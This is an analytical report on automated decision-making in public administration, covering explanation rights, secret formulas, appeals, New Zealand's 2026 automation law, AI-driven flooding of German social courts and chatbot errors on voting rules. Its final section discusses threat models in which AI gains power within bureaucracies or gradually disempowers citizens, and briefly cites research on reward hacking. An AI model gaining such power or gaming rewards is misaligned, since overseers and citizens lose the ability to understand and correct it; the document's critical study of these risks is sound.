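| Individual explanation | Which data and rules led to this result | A person with a wrong fact in her file, and her adviser | Whether the rule is sound or fair |
| Counterfactual | Which differences would have changed the result | A person who can correct or change one of those facts | Facts that the system never considered |
| System-wide audit | Patterns of error and unequal treatment | Regulators, courts, campaigners and future applicants | Whether one particular decision was wrong |

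Counterfactuals are attractive because they are brief and can keep the formula secret. But the version the CJEU described covers only the data "taken into account". The department could truthfully have told the woman in the refuge that it would have accepted her if she had held settled status, which would have been useless to her because the official's mistake was to overlook her child's schooling. An agency can also choose among many true counterfactuals, and the easiest to state may be something the person can't change, such as her age.

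When an agency can't feasibly explain each decision separately, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that it publish stable principles stating what its system should and shouldn't do, send short letters with reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and offer a predictable second look. This seems reasonable for sorting correspondence. For a refused benefit, general principles would help the claimant about as little as the standard residence letter did, so most of the protection would have to come from the second look.

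### Getting the evidence

An explanation can be wrong if whoever writes it is dishonest or incompetent. CK had reason to doubt hers because it contradicted the result. The expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

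Few people would find such a list helpful as an explanation, but a statistician could use it to test an explanation. The CJEU dealt with explanation and testing separately. CK is entitled to a plain account. If the agency claims that part of the information is a trade secret or concerns other people, it must show that part to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

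Secrecy is also a familiar obstacle in the United States. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, warns in *Principles for Fairer More Responsive Automated Decision Systems* (2023) that claims that information is proprietary, or fears that people will "game" the system, can block efforts to learn how benefit software works. The worry about gaming is sometimes justified, for example when a fraud score relies on signs that a fraudster could easily avoid. It is much weaker for eligibility rules, because a claimant who learns that a school place counts and then sends proof of one has met the condition.

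In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), American teachers challenged the scores used to rate their work. The school district calculated the scores with software from SAS, which compared pupils' test results with predicted results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated the method as a trade secret, and even the district could not check the calculations. An expert for the teachers got limited access but could not reproduce the scores.

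The judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Scores might be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a typing error in the data. The district did not promptly correct even known mistakes, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change the scores of all the others. The judge rejected the teachers' claim that using the scores was irrational. In a later settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify.

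The judge reasoned that if a public body's secret formula is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using it for important decisions, and the company can keep its trade secret. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, was stricter with suppliers. In its December 2019 ruling on the software that had assigned teachers to schools, it held that a company supplying tools for the exercise of public power must accept the transparency that such power requires.

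The Council of State had already decided a related case that April. The software had given some teachers' preferred places to colleagues ranked below them. The judges accepted automation and encouraged it for large numbers of routine cases, but they treated the program's rule as an administrative rule written in mathematical form. Citizens must therefore be able to learn who made the rule, what data it uses and what it gives priority to. The formula must be translated into the legal rule behind it, and a court must be able to review it fully. In December the judges added that a human must be able to check and overrule the result, and that the program must not discriminate.

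The Italian approach gives the public more than the others do, at least formally. But Privacy Network still had to ask for the teachers' code, and got it three years later.

### Reaching someone who can change the result

The Houston officials who used the scores could not have explained them. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron draw on cases like this in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) to argue more broadly that legislatures give agencies power because officials have expertise and can use judgement where a general law would be too crude. On their account, an agency that passes its decisions to software it doesn't understand, often bought from a vendor, gives up the qualities that justified its power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* summarises their argument as showing that automation can weaken fair procedure, the giving of reasons, public participation and review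 by courts at the same time.

Agencies have always hired outside experts, and a good program can contain more expertise than a tired official. Calo and Citron accept that technology can make agencies more capable. Their argument is strongest when nobody inside the agency can answer a question about the software or depart from its result. It is weaker against the Danish property valuations, where the authorities chose a method because they could explain it.

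Since November 2025, aged-care assessors in Australia have had to use a tool whose classification they can't override. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, many people whose health had deteriorated asked for a new assessment and got a lower level of support. At the time of the report, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, regardless of outcome. The Senate had passed a bill that would make the tool support professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not yet approved it.

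More information would not have helped those assessors, who could see that a result was wrong and had no power to change it. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, make a general argument of this kind. Most explanations of AI, they write, are too technical for the public, cover only the model and not the organisation around it, and give people no way to change anything. Like Stohl and colleagues, they separate releasing information from making it usable. (They also contrast AI with human bureaucracy, whose decisions they consider complex but comprehensible, which is rather generous to the office that sent the residence letter.)

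One of their examples is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Its design kept workers apart, so they could not warn each other about clients who treated them badly. Outsiders built a tool called Turkopticon that let workers share this information and use it to find better jobs. The information helped because workers could pool it and turn down jobs. A benefit claimant can't take her claim to a different government, so she depends more on somebody with formal authority, or on an organisation that acts for many people, as the teachers' union did in Houston.

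Disclosure still matters, because without it that organisation has nothing to act on. But publishing the formula would have done little for a Houston teacher if the district had kept refusing to correct her score.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to traditional Medicare, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 81.7% of those appeals.

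Out of 1,000 refusals, people challenged 117 and won about 96. Nobody contested the other 883. The share of all refusals that were mistaken would be about one in ten if those 883 were all right, and about eight in ten if they were wrong as often as the contested ones. The true share is probably in between, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some reversals also happen because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. The statistics cover all refusals, whether made by people or software, so they don't show whether automated decisions are worse.

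An agency can't take a small number of appeals as proof that its software works. Few appeals may mean few mistakes, but they may also mean that people did not understand the decision letter or were too ill to reply.

Winning can also take too long to be worth much. In early 2026 British benefit claimants won most of their hearings, but only after about eight months. CK had a final judgment in her favour in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025. Even the CJEU's ruling that year only interpreted the law, and the case went back to Vienna for a decision, according to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Hardly anyone would go through this over a €10 phone contract, though the ruling may help many people who never have to sue.

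### New Zealand's 2026 law

On 29 May 2026, New Zealand's Parliament introduced and passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, which gives the country's benefits agency, the Ministry of Social Development, a much broader power to automate. Crimp explains in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that the government used urgency, a procedure that skips the committee stage at which the public can comment. The bill received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

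The ministry could already automate certain tasks. The new law lets it approve a system to make any decision under specified provisions. A New Zealand Gazette notice, *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), lists what software may do from 1 July in the yearly reviews of two benefits for people who look after other people's children. The software may continue a payment if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspend it if they do not respond in time.

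In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister, Louise Upston, says the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them simple, and that automating the simple ones would reduce delays and errors and give case managers more time with clients. The law leaves eligibility for benefits unchanged and includes requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* adds that the ministry will tell people when an automated process made a decision about them, that a person will carry out every review, and that the systems do not use generative AI. The promises of notice and human review cover two of the stages at which challenges often fail.

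Menéndez March (2026) presented the Green Party's case against the bill in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*. He argued that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs this week or whether the rules fit its situation, and that Robodebt showed the consequences of automating such decisions. Blueprint for Free Speech, in *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, objects to the lack of hearings and to the government's redaction of the impact statement. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power. The ministry also acknowledges there that it did not specifically consult Māori, who are overrepresented among people on benefits.

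The minister describes what the ministry plans to automate, which is straightforward decisions without discretion, while the critics worry about what such a broad power would allow later. On the current plans, the comparison with Robodebt is weak, since the software mostly checks for a reply and does not estimate anybody's income. But both schemes penalise people who do not reply. When a child turns 18, the ministry will now remove the child from the caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still in education and financially dependent. The ministry expects this change to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years, but its estimate does not separate families who no longer qualify from those who miss the letter.

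A few months later, something similar went wrong with yearly checks the ministry had begun under an earlier law, a 2025 Act. The checks covered about 330,000 people, and the ministry suspended payments to those who did not respond in time. Staff expected a third of respondents to report a change in circumstances, but around 80% did, and many replied on paper. The ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that the resulting backlog led it to wrongly suspend payments to 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 people receiving supplementary payments. A gap in the law also affected the winter energy payments of 16,270 pensioners and veterans.

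Both problems affected Tom Evison, who is 84. He took his documents to the local office on 21 July, a week before the deadline, but the ministry still stopped part of his money on 28 July. This left him about $200 short that fortnight, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*. The ministry paid him back the following week.

Staff and clients had been raising the energy payment problem since 30 April. The Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports that the ministry told them the system was working as the law intended, which was technically correct. The ministry treated each complaint as one client's concern, and senior managers heard of the problem only on 13 August. The ministry then had to check 51,000 files individually to find out how many people the backlog had affected. Everyone got their arrears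 but no compensation, because the law does not provide for any.

The review blames poor drafting and a bad forecast of the workload, while Menéndez March blames automation, which in his view bombards people with demands without any guarantee that enough staff will be there to deal with the answers. These explanations are fairly compatible. Automation made it easy to ask hundreds of thousands of people for information and to stop their payments on a fixed date, but staff still had to read the replies.

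Social Security Scotland limits this risk by using automated decisions only when the outcome is favourable (mygov.scot, *Automated decision making*). For the Scottish Child Payment, a computer makes the award if the application meets the criteria and passes the case on if it does not. A backlog could still delay an award, but the software could not stop a pensioner's payment while his reply sat unread.

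## Whether AI can make government easier to understand

New Zealand's backlog formed because the ministry had too few staff to read the replies it had asked for. Language models can read text at low cost, and the best-developed case for AI in government is based on this ability. Caputo thinks AI could end the trade-off between a capable government and one that outsiders can supervise, because it can read records that only scarce experts could handle before. He also expects checking a decision to take less work than making one, and an audit of one system covers every case it decides.

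Legislators could use an AI model to find the assumptions behind a technical rule. Suppose a rule costs $100 million today and will prevent $200 million of harm in 20 years. Economists discount future benefits by a percentage for each year of waiting. The benefit is worth about $111 million today at 3% a year but only about $52 million at 7%, so the rule is worthwhile only at the lower rate. A congressional aide might never find that percentage in a long analysis, but could ask the model which assumptions the conclusion depends on and how the conclusion would change under different ones. Judges could ask where an agency had answered a particular objection.

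For citizens, Caputo proposes tools that explain a draft rule with links to the official record and help people turn a worry into a comment the agency has to address. He also wants refusal letters to give reasons specific to each case. His sample letter refusing a disability claim says that the medical evidence did not rule out sedentary work, names jobs the claimant could still do, and describes the evidence an appeal would need.

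He is most optimistic about decisions like these, where officials apply fairly fixed criteria to many cases. On questions of value, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, he thinks AI should set out the choice and leave the decision to people.

An agency that runs the tool that explains its rules can also slant the explanations, by dwelling on a rule's benefits and mentioning its drawbacks only briefly. Caputo would require the tool to present the best arguments for credible alternatives, and would have an independent body check samples of its answers. Publishing the full record would also help, because people could then ask a model the agency doesn't control.

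### Three proposals and one refused claim

Suppose an American warehouse worker with a damaged back claims disability benefit. An AI system reads his medical file and concludes that he could do a desk job, and the agency refuses him. Caputo's three legal proposals would each affect what he can do next. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The dossier on the system would become part of the official record, so his lawyer could use it in court. It would cover the system's purpose and versions, the data behind it, its error rates for different kinds of case, how much a human reviews, who is responsible, and what the vendor refuses to disclose. The lawyer might find that the system wrongly refuses 4% of claimants with typed medical reports and 11% of those with handwritten ones. If the worker's doctor writes by hand, the lawyer would have a reason to check how the system processed the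 report, though the higher error rate wouldn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

The dossier's change log might also show that the agency switched to a new version of the model three weeks before the refusal. Under the material-model-change trigger, the agency would have run both versions on the same test files. If it had set its limit at one percentage point, and the old version approved 40% of the files and the new one 37%, it would have had to give notice of the change and explain the expected effect. Caputo would also count a change in reasoning as material. If the old version relied mainly on work history and the new one on medical evidence, the worker needs to know this to decide which documents to send, even if the approval rate is the same.

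It is less clear how much procedure the trigger would require. Caputo describes it as lighter than full rulemaking, but he also argues that an update that changes the standard being applied amends the rule and should go through the ordinary amendment process. For an agency that updates its model several times a year, the difference between the two procedures could determine whether it uses AI at all.

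Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", the judge would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored the software to a set standard and obtained independent verification, rather than try to work out whether the software reasoned well. If the agency had done so, she would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. The worker could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as the gap for handwritten reports, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

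This could go wrong for him if the judge extends the presumption too far. A system that is right 96% of the time may pass a good audit and still be wrong about his back. The presumption would have to cover the software but not its finding about him, and the two are hard to separate when the software made the finding.

Caputo accepts that his scheme would fail if audits became more expensive in step with the systems they examine, because the dossier would then be one more layer of procedure. If an audit costs $2 million and the agency decides 500,000 claims a year, one audit a year adds $4 to the cost of each claim, while an audit for every monthly update adds $48. The scheme therefore depends on reusing most of an audit when the model changes, which nobody has yet shown can be done at this scale.

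### What an agent can do for an applicant

Applicants can use AI without waiting for any of these reforms. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches what AI agents can do to the three kinds of administrative burden. For the woman in the refuge, an agent could have reduced the learning costs by reading the residence rules and asking about her child and her spouse. It could have reduced the compliance costs by collecting the school letter and payslips, filling in the form and tracking the one-month deadline. When the department had not replied after six weeks, the agent could have followed up, sparing her some of the psychological cost of explaining her situation again.

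Schmitz and colleagues cite measured gains from easier access, but these mostly come from older technology. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, and online registration has consistently increased the number of registered voters. In the Pennsylvania food assistance trial, help with applications raised enrolment. An AI agent might provide that kind of help at far lower cost, but the trial did not test one.

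People already use AI to try to understand government. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government. In the taz interview *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, Christine Fuchsloch, president of Germany's Federal Social Court, describes claimants who upload an official notice and ask an AI whether it is correct and what they could challenge. She finds this understandable because few lawyers want such badly paid cases. One recent claimant had asked 25 lawyers, and all refused. She says some people who go to court with AI's help win extra benefits or prevent a cut, but clearly not the majority.

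### Agentic flooding

If applying and complaining become easier, more people will do both, and offices may not be able to cope. Schmitz and colleagues call it agentic flooding when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

Language models searched for examples in 12 countries and found 2,288 candidate services. A human reviewer made the final choice. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. In total, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified. Government officials said AI was involved in 58 of them, and only outside sources said so in the other 26.

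In 87% of the cases, the main mechanism was that language models can write legal-sounding text with little effort, while people still did the rest by hand. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and both changes occurred at some services.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show that AI caused any of these surges. They collected only positive cases, just 25 of which have figures over time, and some of those figures were already rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials' mistakes might not be independent, because officials in different countries read much the same news about AI, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog.

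#### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits and health insurance, and claimants generally don't pay court fees or need a lawyer. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI. That figure probably covers only urgent applications, in which claimants ask for a quick temporary ruling. In *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*, Bindra reports a survey in which urgent cases rose by 47% nationally and ordinary claims by 10%.

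State figures show the same difference. Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026) gives the figures for Lower Saxony. For North Rhine-Westphalia, Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) gives the figures for ordinary claims, and DW's *Processos gerados por IA inundam tribunais na Alemanha* (2026) gives those for urgent ones.

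| State | Ordinary claims | Urgent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Saxony, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 11,685 to 14,120 (up 21%) | 1,495 to 3,083 (up 106%) |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 60,671 in 2024 to 66,308 in 2025 (up 9%) | About 1,400 in the first quarter of 2025 to 3,600 a year later |

The vice-president of Lower Saxony's higher social court mainly blames AI for the rise in cases. In Berlin, cases rose by 28% this year. Marcus Howe, a judge and court spokesman there, told DW that AI was certainly part of the reason, but that tougher benefit sanctions might be another. Judges can usually recognise AI-written claims, which is good evidence that people are using AI, but it doesn't show how many of them would have gone to court without it.

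The courts have also kept working. North Rhine-Westphalia received far more ordinary claims in 2018 (89,384) than in 2025. The court in Duisburg attributes a jump in urgent cases largely to AI, but its average case took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8 the year before, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). The greater danger is that people with ordinary claims will wait longer, because judges must deal with urgent applications first.

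Long complaints add to the work. The president of the Potsdam court received an 800-page complaint, which would take more than three working days to read at two minutes a page.

#### Australian information requests

In Australia, the federal government cited a wave of AI-written requests when it considered bringing back fees for freedom of information. IDM's *FOI System Costs Soar $A61 Million* describes a report by the Australia Institute, a think tank, that casts doubt on whether applicants are the problem. Agencies decided 21,000 requests in 2023–24, down from a peak of 34,000 in 2016–17. But each request took 51 hours on average, up from 13 in 2006–07, which the institute attributes to officials spending more time on refusing access. The figures end in mid-2024, so they wouldn't show a later wave of AI-written requests.

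### Fees or capacity

A government can respond to a flood of requests by discouraging them or by increasing its capacity to handle them. Fees are popular because an office that already takes payments can introduce them quickly. The minister of justice in the German state of Hesse has suggested a €15 fee for urgent applications. But a fee deters people who can't afford it, however strong their case, and claimants in these courts are often there because an agency has cut their income. Fuchsloch and VdK, a large welfare association, oppose fees for this reason. A fee also doesn't shorten an 800-page complaint.

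A flood of machine-written requests can become a reason to make government less open. In Australia, a fee of A$50 for freedom of information requests would raise about A$479,000 a year, or 0.6% of the system's cost, so it could ease the pressure only by discouraging requests. The bill proposing the fee would also have let agencies refuse requests likely to take more than 40 hours and withhold more cabinet documents, although the Robodebt commission had recommended repealing the existing exemption for those documents.

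Adding capacity keeps access open but takes longer than imposing fees or similar barriers. In 21 of the 84 cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had responded by introducing AI tools, mostly for a single step such as sorting comments. In 14 they had made requests harder or more expensive to submit, and in 13 they had made small changes to the service. Schmitz and colleagues expect unprepared governments to fall back on fees and similar barriers, because nothing else works fast enough once a surge has begun. They recommend identifying vulnerable services now, building digital identity checks into them, and determining which responses are legal.

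Some remedies need little technology. German social courts already have offices where claimants can explain a problem in person and have staff put it into a suitable form for free. Fuchsloch wants more people to know about them. VdK's Holger Lange suggests limiting claims to a few pages, as some European courts do. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), an association of judges, proposes an assisted online route. Agencies could also reduce demand by sending notices that people can understand without a chatbot.

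### When machines write to machines

According to Bindra, the German state of Baden-Württemberg is developing an AI assistant to structure and summarise long court submissions, and selected social courts will test it from next year. Germany's justice ministers endorsed similar uses in civil cases, provided the parties keep their right to be heard (Justizministerkonferenz, *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten*, 2026).

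Suppose a man's housing benefit is too low because the office missed a rent increase in March. He only has to send in his new lease, but he doesn't know this. He asks a chatbot for help, and it writes 40 pages, mostly about constitutional principles, with the rent increase on page 31. The court's software condenses this to a page about constitutional principles. The judge rejects those arguments, and the man asks his chatbot to explain the ruling. It clearly explains why his constitutional argument failed and offers to draft an appeal. Every document may be easy to read, but the man still doesn't know that sending in the lease would have been enough.

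Howe told DW that AI-written claims are already so impersonal that he struggles to see the real problem, and that they contain arguments the computer invented and the claimants don't care about. Fuchsloch thinks claimants' false expectations may be the most important problem. When a court finds no merit in a claim, she says, the claimant gets angry with the court rather than doubting the AI, and asks the AI for the next submission.

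The man's case would go better if his chatbot first asked what had changed since the last correct payment, then wrote three sentences and attached the lease. The court would have a fact to check, and he would know what his case was about. Both versions use the same technology, but they differ in whether it gets the relevant fact from him and keeps it visible. Courts could encourage this with a page limit and a form where people state which fact the office got wrong.

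Court success rates don't yet show whether AI leaves claimants better informed. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the social court cases that ended in a ruling in 2025, compared with 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The rate had already been falling, and the figures don't separate claims written with AI from the rest.

### How often chatbots get the rules wrong

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that real voters ask. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that about 14% of the answers given in October on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. About 6% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district,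 Anthropic's Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers and was continuing to test them. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

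Forum AI, a start-up, separately tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of their answers about the election, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash put the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania a week too late. Google told AFP it was focused on helping voters find reliable information and had strict protections on election topics.

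These results are worrying because voting deadlines are public and the same for everyone in a state, whereas entitlement to a benefit often depends on a person's history. But chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise do. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters won't spend hours in a county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI, but that the tools are becoming more accurate. Chatbots also did fairly well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time on average.

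The election tests also differ from Caputo's proposal in that the chatbots drew on whatever they found online, while his tools would answer from a fixed official record and cite the passage. A model that reads a claimant's refusal letter may make fewer mistakes about it than one that has to find a deadline on the web, but it can still be wrong about the law the refusal is based on.

### Relying on a second model

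A voter can check a model's answer by asking a second model. If each model is wrong 14% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 2% of questions. But if both rely on the same outdated web page, they will give the same wrong date, and the share of questions both get wrong could be as high as 14%. When the models disagree, the voter knows that at least one answer is wrong but still has to check the official site to find out which to believe.

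Even a correct second model may give its user only a verdict. People often rely on experts without understanding them, which can be sensible when the expert has a good record and has to answer for mistakes. Caputo's deference to audit is one form of this reliance. Judges trust auditors, who trust their tests, and he argues that outsiders can check the whole chain against results. A judge could reasonably accept a benefits system on this basis without understanding how it works.

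A claimant understands the decision on her claim only if, after using the model, she can say for herself which finding defeated the claim, point to the evidence for it, and predict what would have changed the result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a similar test when they asked people to predict the apartment model's output. For the woman in the refuge, a chatbot's answer that her refusal "appears legally sound" is only a second opinion, but she can check the letter herself if the answer is that it never mentions her child's schooling, which could give her a right to reside.

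## Whether a whole administration run by AI could escape human understanding

The woman in the refuge has one letter to check, but a whole administration would be much harder to check if AI systems drafted the rules, decided the claims, answered the complaints, audited the results and wrote the reports that ministers read. No government works like this yet, so the arguments about it are mostly forecasts, with some support from history and a few experiments.

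An administration would escape human understanding if people could no longer work out how it reached its decisions, even by pooling everything they knew. Nobody fully understands a large ministry today, but for almost every part of it, some official can explain how that part works, and a court or parliamentary committee can call her to do so. People might still control an administration they couldn't understand, since a minister can switch off a system without knowing how it works. Conversely, citizens may understand a government and still be unable to change it.

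### Harari's argument about power without a revolt

Harari thinks people should worry less about killer robots than about AI that works in offices. He makes the case in his book *Nexus* and in the Financial Times essay of October 2024, where the story of the clay tablets supports the first of four premises:

1. In large societies, power runs through documents. People who handle tax records, payrolls and statutes can move money and even soldiers.
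2. Bureaucracy is an artificial environment in which a narrow skill can have enormous effects. A corporate lawyer dropped into the savannah is no match for a lion, but the survival of lions now depends on lawyers and their paperwork.
3. AI is likely to become far better than people at this kind of work.
4. AI will therefore make more and more decisions, such as who gets a loan, a university place or a prison sentence.

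Harari concludes that AI can gain enormous power without rebelling, because it can take over the system from within.

In 2024 Harari described the AI of the time as "idiot savants" that could play chess or compose text but could not build a robot army. That description is out of date. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) calls agents that plan, use tools and act with little human direction ubiquitous in modern work. The argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, and its third premise becomes more plausible as AI improves. Only the contrast with a robot rebellion gets weaker each year, because Harari dismissed such a rebellion partly on the grounds that the technology did not exist.

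By his Tanner Lecture in Oxford in May 2026, he had a version of his argument that also fits strong AI. According to Video Highlight's summary, *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, he answered the objection that AI works only in narrow environments such as chess by saying that every intelligence, including human intelligence, is confined to some environment. Ancient microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which suited later forms of life, and people have similarly filled the world with data, which suits AI.

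The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. A lawyer who manages a bank's contracts has a lot of influence, but the bank can dismiss her, and it might also be able to dismiss an AI system that decides a million loan applications. In the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari answers that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it makes decisions that its designers did not foresee. His main example is social media, where companies set their algorithms to keep people on the site longer. The algorithms promoted hatred and fear because these worked best, although nobody had asked for that.

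Harari doesn't measure how much political damage this did. Even if it did a great deal, the companies could still change the goal. The example supports the narrower conclusion that software can do serious harm inside an institution whose owners are still in charge and have little reason to intervene.

### What an office loses with its officials

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a conclusion similar to Harari's without assuming that any AI system seeks power. It suggests that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they need people to pay taxes, fight in the army and staff the offices. Officials apply the law with some judgement, and police and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI does most of this work, a government needs much less cooperation from its citizens.

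They compare this to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and so can ignore taxpayers. The comparison shows that the danger is real, but not that it is unavoidable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Governments would still have reasons to let AI run their administration. They compete with other states, and AI may be cheaper and more consistent than officials. It also offers rulers more control, since an AI system that follows instructions won't take bribes, build its own following or object on grounds of conscience.

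Human understanding of the administration would fade gradually. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards would still meet, but might need more AI to review anything. Public services could improve throughout, with less crime and petty corruption, so people might see little to complain about. In the extreme case, citizens could not follow the law without AI help.

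Officials who know what an office is doing can also tell outsiders. If an unlawful scheme needs 200 officials, and each has a 1% chance of going to a journalist, the chance that at least one will do so is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). If AI does most of the work and only five people know about the scheme, the chance falls to about 5%.

Officials don't decide independently of one another, because they share a culture and fear the same managers. Robodebt went on for years despite a whistleblower and repeated warnings from inside government. Human officials also carried out Romania's citizenship review. Refusing orders isn't always admirable either, since Prussian officials ignored Frederick the Great's decrees against serfdom. Replacing officials with AI would remove a real safeguard, though one that has often failed.

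Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which every feedback makes the next loss of influence more likely and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People might organise against AI in government long before it ran everything, and their resistance could slow or reverse the change.

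Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and they expect countries that hold back from using AI to lose ground to those that don't. Jedlička gives good reasons to think the outcome is open, but he doesn't show that resistance would come in time. People would also have to notice what they are losing, which is hard when public services are getting faster.

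### Who owns the machines

The historian Jill Lepore focuses more on the people behind the technology. In February 2026 she gave two lectures at Yale, "Government by Machine" and "What Robots Want", on what she calls the Artificial State. The abstract in *Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Yale University* (2026) defines it as a digital infrastructure that governments and companies use to organise and automate public debate. In an interview broadcast by NSPR (2026), she describes it as "government by machine instead of government by consent".

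Lepore doesn't object to all automation. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she counts tabulating machines for the census and computers that process veterans' benefits as ordinary parts of modern government. She says in Aventine's *The Uncertainty Boom* (2026) that the trouble built up slowly, as one apparently good idea followed another. The layers of legal procedure that Caputo describes grew in much the same way, without anyone deciding how much there should be in total.

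Harari sees the machines themselves as the outsiders in the system. Lepore thinks the Artificial State only looks machine-driven and that a handful of billionaires direct it, according to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*. If she is right, the public's main problem is that it can't hold the owners responsible, and explaining the software better would not help much. Medicare's WISeR programme fits this description fairly well, since private companies review treatment using systems that patients know almost nothing about.

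Most of Lepore's examples, however, come from elections and social media, so we can learn little from them about how offices decide cases. She admits that some are symbolic, such as the "supreme court" that Facebook set up to rule on disputed posts. In *Rule by automation*, a review of Lepore's book, Szalai (2026) finds Lepore's picture of the democracy that machines are replacing almost sentimental. Someone who dealt with the old benefits office might agree, having never felt that it governed by consent.

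Lepore also sees signs that the Artificial State is starting to fall. Voters across the United States have been removing officials who approved large data centres. Jedlička expects this sort of resistance. But neighbours can see a data centre, while a ministry can install a new eligibility model without anyone outside noticing.

### AI as one more social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think much of this debate relies too heavily on science fiction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise relations among people by simplifying a complicated world. A price leaves out almost everything about how a product was made, a census category leaves out most of a person's life, and a language model is a compressed version of an enormous body of text.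 Each simplification loses information, and the loss harms some people more than others.

One of Farrell and Shalizi's examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. If, hypothetically, the top grade allowed up to 2% dirt, a grain elevator owner could buy one load with 1% dirt and another with 3%, pay less for the second, mix them equally and sell everything as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to put many more people in this position, since even experts often can't tell what a model has left out.

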